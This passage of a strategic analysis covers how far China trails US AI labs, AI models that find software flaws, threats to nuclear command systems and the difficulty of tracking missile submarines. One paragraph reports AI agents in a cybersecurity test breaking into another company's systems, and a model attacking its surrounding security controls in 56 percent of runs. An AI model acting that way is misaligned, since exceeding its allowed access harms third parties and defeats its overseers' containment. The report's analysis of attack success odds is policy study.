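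Followers also learn from published research, hear about promising techniques through informal contacts, and buy specialised training data months after the leaders did, at a fraction of the price. Hiring spreads knowledge too. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and more and more of them stay there to work.

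Even so, copying an idea takes time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a company that understood a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader moved further ahead. Stealing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could remove this delay by giving the follower a finished copy, but the follower would still have to do its own research to build the next model.

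The measured lag therefore applies while American companies sell access to most of their best models. A government that kept a model secret, and kept spies out, would leave its rivals much less to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without being able to copy American models, which may be a better figure for a secret military programme than seven months.

### What holds followers back

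Chips are the main constraint on Chinese developers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Nvidia designed the H800 chip with slower connections between chips so that it could still sell it legally, and Washington closed that loophole in 2023. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips of various kinds, some of them smuggled. He thinks the controls cannot stop purchases on that scale but can stop a company from acquiring a million chips, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

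Anthropic calls the chip export controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese models are close only because of talent, loopholes and distillation. Anthropic competes with those models, so it has an interest in this view. Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips, argues that a ban creates customers for Huawei, its Chinese competitor. Amodei conceded that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but thought this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to come by 2030.

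Judging by IFP's numbers, tighter controls that doubled the American advantage from 16-fold to 32-fold would add only about three months to the lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and if four doublings are worth 13 months, each is worth a little over three.

Computing power matters far more for using a model than these three months suggest. If China stole the best American model but had only a sixteenth of the United States' computing power to run it, it could run only about a sixteenth as many copies. That might not matter for one brilliant piece of analysis, but it would matter a great deal for putting millions of AI workers onto weapons research or searching every satellite image of a continent each hour. Computing power for such work is already scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the small units of text that models process, appears to be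 growing much faster than supply.

China's AI companies are also short of money. According to 80,000 Hours, the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because they give their best models away. A state could make up the difference if it thought the matter urgent, but it would still have to obtain the chips.

### Whether automated research could widen the lead

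The main reason to expect larger leads than in the past is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* lists it as one way the United States could pull further ahead of China. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

If AI progress speeds up, a constant lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability. The top score on Epoch's index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so a four-month lag equals about 5 points. If automated research sped up progress fivefold, the same lag would equal 25 points, roughly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

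| Rise in the top score | Value of a 4-month lag | Value of a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 5 points | 9 points |
| 30 points a year | 10 points | 18 points |
| 75 points a year | 25 points | 44 points |

Epoch AI measured a gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. At 15 points a year, 8 points takes a little over six months to cover, which agrees with the stricter figure. Epoch's four-month figure, which would imply a gap of only 5 points at that rate, comes from the lenient test.

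The table assumes that the follower speeds up as much as the leader. Suppose instead that the leader gains 75 points a year, while a follower that starts 5 points behind continues to gain 15. After a year the gap is 65 points. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two ways to express such a gap in time: how long ago the leader passed the follower's current level, which here is about 10 months, and how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which is more than four years. Published lags almost always use the first measure, so they would understate the danger in this situation.

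The index also does not measure military value. A model that scores 25 points higher might write far better software but still be unable to find a submarine if the necessary sensors do not exist.

The evidence from 2026 that the feedback has begun is mixed. Amodei told Patel in their interview that AI was writing 90 percent of the lines of code at Anthropic, but he called this a very weak criterion, since engineers also design, test and manage the work. Patel replied that he saw no surge of new software in the wider world. Epoch's scores do not show a clear acceleration either. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top score rose by 11 points, or about 16 a year, close to the earlier pace. The average lag of open-weight models grew from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four in early 2026, but a change that small could have many causes.

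A steady rise in scores does not rule out a feedback loop. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI assistance could already be keeping progress from slowing. Companies may also be using their strongest systems internally, where public indexes cannot score them. Still, as of spring 2026, the public record showed no sign of the fivefold acceleration in the example.

The leader also might not keep the benefit to itself. AI research is mostly software work, and ChinaTalk believes Chinese companies have copied most, and come closest to the American ones, in coding. A follower with a good coding model could automate its own research a few months later. But it would have fewer chips for experiments, and Epoch's Anson Ho sees little reason to expect companies with less computing power to discover improvements faster. An automated research race would therefore probably favour the side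 with more chips, even if both sides had similar models.

### From better models to military use

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid jump in military capability. If the gains came gradually, other states could run their own projects and keep rough parity. The paper compares this to the Industrial Revolution, when technologies spread through economies over time. A state could then gain more from using AI widely than from inventing it first.

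Even keen users need time to adopt AI. Amodei told Patel that large companies take up Anthropic's coding tool many months later than start-ups, although a single developer can install it easily. Lawyers must approve it, security staff must check it, and someone has to rewrite old software to work with it. Armed forces face similar hurdles, and must also train units, change their plans and keep the system working under attack. Even with the atomic bomb, whose importance was obvious, the US Air Force still had only a handful of crews who could deliver it two and a half years after the first test.

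The country with the second-best model may be quicker to use it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* finds that researchers tied to the People's Liberation Army, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences have done much of the published Chinese work on distilling models without detection. The Chinese armed forces can start building with the models they have before Chinese companies reach the frontier.

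Under the window test, a difference in adoption speed can outweigh a lead in AI. Suppose the rival is 7 months behind in AI, and the leader's armed forces need 24 months to turn a model into a working system for planning air operations. If the rival's forces need only 12 months, they have the system after 7 + 12 = 19 months, and the leader's window is 19 − 24 = −5 months. If the two forces swap speeds, the rival needs 7 + 24 = 31 months and the leader needs 12, so the window could last 19 months unless the rival finds a counter sooner.

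## AI models that find software flaws, and the security of nuclear command systems

In 2026 two AI models passed a threshold in one narrow field, finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Armed forces may need years to turn a better model into better planning of air operations, but a model that can break into a network is already close to being a weapon. Cyberattack is therefore the most likely area for a window of military advantage to open. Winter-Levy also considers it the most plausible way for AI to threaten a nuclear command system.

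### What the models can do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its staff had used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

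The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model separately. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first scouting to full takeover, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

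AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, focused on industrial control systems, that no earlier model had finished. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview was well above that trend, but AISI cannot tell by how much, because the model solved the six longest tasks in AISI's collection, which take an expert 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt.

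These were easy targets in some respects. The 32-step network had about 20 computers and nobody defending it, and the model started with access to the network and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The evidence on Astra goes further. OpenAI sorts its models by how dangerous their abilities are, and in February 2026 it released the first one that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for Astra. It confirmed that level on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

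- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help;
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's specialists watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. The security firm Irregular tested the model on current commercial hardware and software. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63 percent on the easy tasks, compared with 14 percent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the medium tasks, Astra's success rate was 30 percent, compared with 15 percent for Sol.

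### Restricted release as a head start

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix its flaws before attackers had a similar model. The 11 named partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million worth of use. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

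OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra. It released the model on 3 September but at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with other defenders to follow. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes an arrangement in which approved security firms use the company's restricted models on behalf of their customers, who never receive the models.

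Repairing the flaws has been slower than finding them, and defenders were still far from finished more than six months after the Mythos announcement. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking the reports, passing them to the right people and getting repaired software into use. So many serious flaws emerged in late October, including one in the programming platform GitLab, that people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, takes reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system is working, but expects the number of newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

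The head start also helps rival states, because when a Glasswing partner repairs Linux or a web browser, Russian and Chinese users can install the repair too. A government that wanted to use the flaws as weapons would have to keep them secret and leave its own citizens' computers exposed. The United States could still make that choice with a future model. Anthropic has discussed both the offensive and defensive abilities of Mythos Preview with American officials. The US government has also shown that it can control access to such models by issuing an export control directive to suspend all access to the company's later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

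### How long Anthropic was alone

Anthropic's public lead over its nearest competitor lasted less than a month. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the end of April, and it finished AISI's 32-step simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result as the first version of Mythos Preview. The newer version of Mythos Preview was still ahead, and Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks before it was announced. But OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it.

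Open-weight models are a better guide to what a rival state could have, since any state can run them without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they lag the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on the simulated network it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months.

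Other testers rated GLM-5.2 closer to the best models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found it level with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. The length of the tasks probably explains much of the disagreement, because a model can be good at spotting a flaw and still fail partway through an attack with dozens of steps. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports this explanation. It found that the best closed models have a smaller lead in security knowledge than in the ability to keep a long operation on track and recover from setbacks.

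None of these comparisons includes an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview. The closest was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos announcement. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it finished the 32-step simulation at least once but reached only step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 22 for Mythos Preview in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, rated it significantly below the newest leading models. A state that depended on open-weight models was therefore more than three months behind Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

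The table applies the window test to these lags. It uses 1 month as the time either side needs to turn a model into a working tool against ordinary software, because Anthropic's staff found thousands of flaws in only a few weeks. The assumed time to repair the most important systems is 6 months. The 13-month lag in the last row is roughly how far behind China might be if it could not copy American models.

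| Rival | Month it has its own tool | Month it has repaired its systems | Leader's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close competitor, 1 month behind, hears of the model at once | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 1 month |
| State relying on open-weight models, 6 months behind, hears of it at once | 6 + 1 = 7 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 5 months |
| State unable to copy, 13 months behind, hears nothing for a year | 13 + 1 = 14 | 12 + 6 = 18 | 13 months |

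By this test, a window of several months against ordinary civilian software is realistic, and secrecy could more than double it. The test also treats the window as closed once the rival has an equally good tool, which overstates the rival's security, because a tool for breaking into networks does not protect its owner's networks. Two states with equal tools could each break into the other's systems, and each would have a reason to do so first.

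### How a nuclear command system works

The American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 systems, according to Lalwani in Rodriguez's interview. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, ground radars pick up the missiles in flight, and other sensors detect nuclear explosions. The information goes to fixed and mobile command posts, where officials assess it and consult the president. An order to launch can travel over several kinds of ground and space communication links.

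States build nuclear command systems to survive a physical attack. Some bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to withstand a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Command aircraft are hard to track because the curvature of the Earth limits how far away radar can detect them. The communication links use different frequencies and software, and Winter-Levy notes that some parts may not use digital technology.

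Old equipment gives some protection against hackers. Until 2019, the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that carries messages to its nuclear forces. An intruder cannot reach a machine like that over the internet, and few outsiders know how it works. But old software can still have flaws, as the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD showed. The greater obstacle for an attacker is getting hold of the software. OpenBSD and Linux are public, so Mythos Preview could read every line of their code. A model needs at least a working copy of a program to examine it, and nuclear states keep the software in their command systems secret.

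Modernisation could weaken this protection, because it replaces isolated machines with software and network connections. Much of the new software is likely to be in the warning systems. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former State Department official Chris McGuire says AI "has to be throughout" the American command system, because it will greatly improve early warning and detection. He would exclude it only from the decision to launch.

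The networks around the command system may be easier to enter than the system itself. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that a great many ordinary military sensors, platforms and networks feed into nuclear decisions or could connect to the systems that support them. He has seen no evidence that any state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command system, but he considers its use in the surrounding networks all but certain. An error, or data that an enemy has altered, could then spread from one system to the next. An attacker might be able to mislead the president about what is happening, even if they could not stop a launch order.

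### RAND's cyber "wonder weapon"

In his Senate testimony, Mitre of RAND imagined an AI company announcing a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans, available "at the touch of a button". Such a workforce could search all of an enemy's networks at once. He also described a "splendid first cyber strike" that "completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike", which would let the attacker damage the enemy's networks without fearing the same in return.

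Mitre's example covers only cyber retaliation. He expects such a weapon to upset the military balance in important regions, encourage proliferation and speed up the race for better technology. All of this could happen while every nuclear missile still worked. The weapon would be decisive against a nuclear power only if it could also stop the order to launch.

Redundancy makes it very difficult to disable a nuclear command system's communications. By July 2026, the best result by an AI model on AISI's simulated network was 7 successes in 10 attempts. If an attacker had to disable five independent communication channels at once, with a 70 percent chance against each, the chance of disabling all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. To reach 95 percent, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99 percent per channel. A real nuclear network would also have defenders, and the attacker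 could not try ten times.

The five channels in this example run on different software so that they fail independently. If all five used the same component, a single flaw could disable them all, and the attacker's chance of success would go back up to 70 percent. A state that modernises its command system by using the same commercial product everywhere would save money but lose much of this protection. Even an attacker who disabled all five channels might not prevent retaliation, since Britain and Russia have prepared for their leaders being dead or out of contact.

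Nuclear states can also repair their systems, and their command networks are probably among the best protected they have. They have an advantage over attackers because they can let a model attack their own code and equipment and then fix the flaws it finds, as Glasswing illustrates with civilian software. An attacker cannot safely practise on the real network, so it has to build a copy, and the quality of that copy depends on the attacker's intelligence about a highly secret system. Winter-Levy sees this as one of the main obstacles to a cyberattack on nuclear command.

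He also points to the risk of discovery. An attacker would probably have to get into the network long before a war and stay there, and the defender could find the intrusion at any time. The defender might then remove the intruder and keep quiet, or it might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. It could not easily tell whether the intruder wanted to spy or to disable the system.

AI agents could also break into systems without being ordered to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems when their assigned task was very hard or impossible. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the runs, while Astra never did. A military agent ordered to search an ordinary Russian supply network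 could similarly stray into a network that serves nuclear forces, and Moscow would have no reason to believe it was an accident.

The window test gives a different result for a nuclear command system than for civilian software, because the attacker's conversion time is much longer. Suppose the leader needs 24 months to learn how the system works, get inside it and build a copy to practice on. The rival hears of the new model at once, has a similar one after 6 months, and spends another 12 months searching and repairing its own systems. The result is min(6 + 24, 0 + 18) − 24 = −6 months, so the rival finishes its repairs six months before the attack is ready.

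But intelligence services were already at work before Mythos Preview appeared. Winter-Levy thinks exploitable weaknesses in nuclear networks may already exist. If years of spying had already given both sides access to each other's systems and good knowledge of them, either might need only 2 months to turn a new model into an attack. The window would then be min(6 + 2, 0 + 18) − 2 = 6 months. Its length therefore depends heavily on how much access the attacker already has, which outsiders cannot know.

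### Delay and doubt

Delaying retaliation to gain time for the rest of a first strike, as Winter-Levy suggests, is a more realistic aim than silencing the command system. The value of a delay depends on which weapons the attacker wants to destroy. Land-based missiles take less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so half an hour of confusion could be enough to stop a state from launching its silo-based missiles on warning. Mobile launchers could require a longer delay, because hunting them down could take hours. A submarine can stay submerged for months and retaliate once communications return, so a delay would help the attacker little unless it had already found the submarine.

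A short disruption is also dangerous for the attacker, because it has to begin at exactly the right moment and the victim will notice it. If a nuclear state's warning screens go blank during a crisis, its leaders may assume they are under attack and launch while they still can, causing the retaliation that the attacker wanted to prevent.

A state's doubts about its nuclear forces can do harm even if nobody attacks them. Shanahan warns that if AI could reliably find mobile launchers and submarines, the threatened state would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate and might be more tempted to strike first. The same reasoning applies to a state that distrusts its own command system. Its engineers can never prove that they have found every flaw, and a general's assurance to the president that the launch order will get through is harder to believe after a model has discovered serious flaws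 in every major operating system.

The attacker also has doubts about whether its access will last and whether its tools will work on a system it has never tested. These doubts make an attack less likely, whereas the defender's doubts make a hasty launch more likely. Better AI could increase both sides' doubts at once. A state might then avoid attacking its rival's command system because it thought success unlikely, while the rival, unable to know this, prepared to launch at the first sign of trouble.

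## Tracking missile submarines

An attacker that disables a rival's command system still has to find the rival's missile submarines. Cote (2019) writes that Cold War strategists considered such submarines survivable under all conceivable circumstances, and that mutual assured destruction depended on this belief. The belief was probably too optimistic about Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War.

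### The Cold War window

In the late 1960s, Soviet submarines had to sail close to the United States because their missiles had a short range. Most left from ports in the north-west and passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes how the US Navy laid a network of underwater microphones, called SOSUS, on the seabed there. The network used the deep sound channel, a layer of the ocean that traps sound and carries it for hundreds of miles. It could locate a submarine only roughly, so aircraft and attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, went out to find its position more precisely. Soviet submarines were so noisy that an American one could follow close behind without being heard.

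In the 1980s, longer-range missiles let the Soviet navy keep its submarines in guarded home waters called bastions. These waters were too shallow for the deep sound channel. The US Navy responded by towing microphones behind ships, tapping Soviet undersea cables and sending attack submarines into the bastions.

Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later claimed that an American attack submarine was behind every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that American intelligence on Soviet submarines and mobile missiles was far better than most scholars had assumed. But Jeremiah could speak only for his own fleet, and nobody tested whether the Navy could have sunk every submarine at once. Both accounts are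 compatible with Winter-Levy's judgement that the tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike.

The period when the United States could track Russian missile submarines ended as the submarines became quieter. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites an American general who said in 2021 that Russia's newest attack submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones. Russia's Borei-class missile submarines are only slightly noisier. China's are probably noisier still, but a retired US Navy intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the Navy could not be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to send, down from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

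### How many submarines an attacker must find

States publish little about their patrols, so the numbers at sea are approximate.

| State | Missile submarines | Usually at sea |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | about 8 to 10 |
| Russia | 11 in 2023 | a few |
| China | about 6, with 8 projected | probably at least 1 |
| Britain | 4 | 1 at all times |
| France | 4 | at least 1 at all times |
| India | at least 2 | no constant patrol |

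Pakistan has no ballistic missile submarines, and North Korea has only begun to develop them. Many analysts believe that Israel keeps nuclear cruise missiles on its diesel-electric submarines.

Submarines in port are easy targets, so an attacker would have to find only those at sea. States send more submarines to sea in a crisis, so a surprise attack in peacetime would have to find far fewer. Britain is particularly exposed because an attacker might need to find only one.

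### Why submarines are hard to find

Seawater absorbs radio waves and light but carries sound well, so navies search mainly with sonar. Passive sonar listens for the submarine's own noise. It gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, so the hunter has to manoeuvre to work out where the submarine is. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency active sonar at 50 to 100 kilometres. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much further away and avoid the searcher.

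The range of passive sonar depends on the submarine's speed and the surrounding water. A Chinese naval study that Stefanick cites estimated the ranges at which American sonar could detect submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide near Okinawa. A large seabed array would detect a fast submarine at 50 to 90 kilometres and a slow one at 5 to 63. An array towed behind a ship would detect the slow one at only 1 to 6 kilometres. Background noise in the deep South China Sea varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

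A more sensitive detector also produces more false alarms. Suppose a system divides 3 million square kilometres of ocean into squares of 1 square kilometre and checks each one every hour. If it mistakes noise for a submarine once in every 10,000 checks, it produces 300 false alarms an hour in an area that might contain five submarines.

Stefanick calculated how long ten American attack submarines would take to search 3 million square kilometres, roughly the size of Russia's or China's bastions, under assumptions that favour the hunter. Each submarine moves at 10 kilometres an hour and detects everything within 10 kilometres on either side, with no false alarms and no interference from the defender. Together they cover 2,000 square kilometres an hour and need about 63 days to sweep the area once.

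This would be enough if the missile submarines stayed still, but they can move into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of finding a given submarine after *t* days is then about 1 − e^(−*t*/63), which reaches 95 percent after roughly 180 days. The chance of having found all five submarines is about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent (0.95⁵) after roughly 180 days.

American missile submarines patrol an area about ten times larger, so the same search would take about five years. The only realistic way to track submarines throughout a long crisis is to follow them from port in peacetime, as the US Navy did in the Cold War.

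### Combining many sensors

AI could help by combining faint signals from many sensors into a track, a running estimate of a submarine's position and course. One weak sound might be noise, but a series that fits a plausible course is better evidence. Software can find weaker signals by combining the raw data before deciding whether anything is there, but this requires much more communication between sensors.

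Better software can improve tracking only up to a point. Above a certain density of false alarms, tracking programs join unrelated signals into convincing but false tracks and lose the real submarine, even with unlimited computing power. Stefanick finds that neural networks do best when engineers combine them with models of ocean physics, but that their performance still falls when the signal is weak compared with the noise.

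Sanchez, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, compared AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. He concluded that only AI-enhanced passive sonar offers a real, though incremental, improvement. Pimpale agrees that better sonar processing alone would leave missile submarines with their present advantage. He expects a breakthrough only from several methods working together.

Combining sensors works best if they fail for different reasons. A radar satellite and a microphone could confirm each other's detections, but a submarine that slows down becomes harder for both to detect. The defender can also collect better training data in its own waters, where it has fixed sensors and knows which submarines are its own.

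### Radar satellites that look for wakes

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so a radar satellite could detect a submerged submarine only by its effect on the surface. A moving submarine creates turbulence and underwater waves, which sometimes reach the surface and change the pattern of ripples some distance behind it.

The United States and the Soviet Union both studied this effect for decades. Stefanick cites a 2017 Chinese simulation which found that a satellite could identify a wake under the right conditions. The chance of detection fell sharply if the submarine was slow or deep, or the wind was strong. He knows of no evidence that radar satellites can reliably track a missile submarine on a normal patrol.

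Pimpale argues that a large constellation of satellites could watch the whole world almost continuously in any weather. This is plausible for watching the surface, since radar works at night and through clouds, but too optimistic for detecting wakes, which wind can hide. More satellites would provide more chances to see a wake, but they cannot detect one that never reaches the surface.

AI could improve the search for faint patterns and help engineers understand how wakes spread. Pimpale expects wake detection to work best in shallow bastions, where submarines must stay near the surface, but the defender could use it there too. American attack submarines hunting in a bastion might have to move faster than their targets, and could therefore leave clearer wakes for Chinese or Russian aircraft to look for.

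### Lasers in orbit

A laser satellite sends pulses of blue or green light into the sea and measures the light that returns. Unlike radar, it could detect a submarine that is not moving. Pimpale claims that some lasers can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface, which he considers a typical operating depth, and that China is working on a system that would reach 500 metres.

A rough calculation suggests that, in very clear water, 200 metres is near the depth limit for detecting a submarine with pulses of light from a satellite. Suppose the water removes 3 percent of the light in each metre. Over the 400 metres down and back, only 0.97⁴⁰⁰, or about 5 millionths, of the light survives. Suppose also that a satellite 500 kilometres up sends a 1-joule pulse that hits the submarine in full, the hull reflects a tenth of the light evenly, and the satellite has a one-square-metre telescope.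 Only one or two photons would reach the detector.

If the water removed only 2 percent of the light per metre, about 100 photons would return, so detection at 200 metres is conceivable in exceptionally clear water. At 500 metres, fewer than one photon per thousand pulses would return even in that water. Stefanick's example allows about three pulses on each submarine as the satellite passes, and it already requires a laser of about 2 kilowatts. A published model he cites suggests that 5-joule pulses would approach the limit of eye safety, so they could not safely be made much stronger.

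The Yellow Sea, one of China's bastions, is at most 140 metres deep, so every submarine there is within Pimpale's depth of 200 metres. But coastal water is usually much murkier. If the water removed 10 percent of the light per metre, the signal returning from 100 metres would be thousands of times weaker than the signal from 200 metres in the example with a 3 percent loss per metre.

Clouds also block the light, and they cover between 50 and nearly 80 percent of the Taiwan Strait, depending on the season. Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for a clear day. If each of five submarines is under clear sky half the time, independently of the others, all five are visible together on only about one day in 32. An attacker could wait for such a day, but it would still have to tell the submarines from decoys and destroy them before the clouds returned. The laser also cannot penetrate the sea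 ice that covers some of Russia's patrol areas.

AI could help design better lasers and separate a weak reflection from noise, but it cannot change how seawater absorbs and scatters light. The strongest argument for laser detection is that submarines sometimes have to come closer to the surface. To receive a launch order by very-low-frequency radio, a submarine must bring an antenna within tens of metres of the surface, but it can trail the antenna on a wire or buoy and stay deeper itself.

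### Magnetic sensors and neutrinos

A steel submarine disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, whatever its speed. The disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the range requires a sensor eight times as sensitive. Stefanick gives a normal detection range of about 1 kilometre. Pimpale cites a Chinese superconducting sensor from 2017 that could supposedly detect submarines at 6 kilometres, which would require 216 times the sensitivity of a sensor with a 1-kilometre range.

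Even a range of 6 kilometres is tiny compared with an ocean, so magnetic sensors are useful mainly for confirming a target that something else has already found. AI could make them more sensitive by subtracting more of the natural background, but this would also make them easier to fool with a decoy that has a magnetic field similar to a submarine's. Electric-field sensors are useful only within tens of metres, and gravity sensors seem to offer no advantage over magnetic ones.

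Pimpale's most speculative suggestion is to detect neutrinos, particles that escape from a submarine's reactor and pass through almost anything. He estimates that a reactor emits about 10¹⁸ of them a second. At 100 kilometres, that is about 8 million per square metre each second. The Sun sends roughly 80 million times as many, though mostly at lower energies. Pimpale hopes unproven quantum effects could make detectors vastly more sensitive. Until someone demonstrates those effects, this idea should carry little weight in an estimate for the 2030s.

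### Underwater drones that follow a submarine

Pimpale considers underwater drones the only way to track a submarine once satellites have found it. *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* (Baker, 2024) also warns that drones could make American missile submarines vulnerable. Drones are cheaper and faster to build than attack submarines, and small ones are hard to detect.

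AI would help most by letting drones operate autonomously. A drone following a submarine has to avoid reefs and fishing nets, recognise decoys, and work out the submarine's position from the direction of its sound. Pimpale thinks a small drone could carry software that does this.

Giving a drone enough energy to follow a submarine is a harder problem. A Chinese study estimated that a large drone with an advanced hydrogen and oxygen power system could travel for about 12 days at 9.3 kilometres an hour, covering 2,780 kilometres. At 19 kilometres an hour it would last little more than one day. A missile submarine can stay at sea for months and speed up when needed. Diesel engines would extend the drone's range but make it noisy. Pimpale suggests small nuclear reactors, but Stefanick replies that a nuclear-powered drone would need so much soundproofing that it would cost nearly as much as an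 attack submarine.

Drones with limited range could follow a submarine in relays. Because nobody would know the submarine's route in advance, a replacement would have to be nearby wherever the previous drone ran low on power. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal each other over 10 kilometres and spaces them that far apart on a grid. Covering 10 million square kilometres requires 10,000,000 ÷ 10², or 100,000 drones, and many more would be in repair or on their way to the grid. The table extends his calculation to other areas and distances.

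| Distance between drones | 3 million km² | 10 million km² | 30 million km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 30,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 30 km | 3,300 | 11,000 | 33,000 |
| 100 km | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Stefanick considers 100,000 drones impractical. If each cost $1 million, the fleet would cost $100 billion before maintenance. With the tenfold fall in costs that Pimpale expects from AI, it would cost $10 billion, which a superpower could afford. But cheaper production would not make the drones' signals harder to hear, and a signal that carries 10 kilometres is loud enough for the submarine to detect. If the signals had to be quieter and carried only 5 kilometres, the attacker would need 400,000 drones.

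An attacker could give up secrecy and use active sonar, which might allow its vessels to search from 100 kilometres apart. Low-frequency active sonar typically needs a powerful sound source and a towed array about a mile long, so the vessels would be more like ships than small drones. A thousand of them spread across the Atlantic would be easy to notice, and the United States could jam or sink them in a war. In a bastion, the defender could also use active sonar to find hostile submarines. About 300 sonars might cover the whole area, and they would be close to the defender's ports and protected by its aircraft.

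### Decoys, jamming and guarded waters

The cheapest decoy, a recording of a submarine played underwater, is especially hard to recognise in shallow water, where distant sounds lose their high frequencies. Russia's Rubin design bureau has advertised a more elaborate decoy, the Surrogat-V drone, which can imitate a submarine and has a stated range of 1,400 kilometres. It is not clear whether Russia has put it into service.

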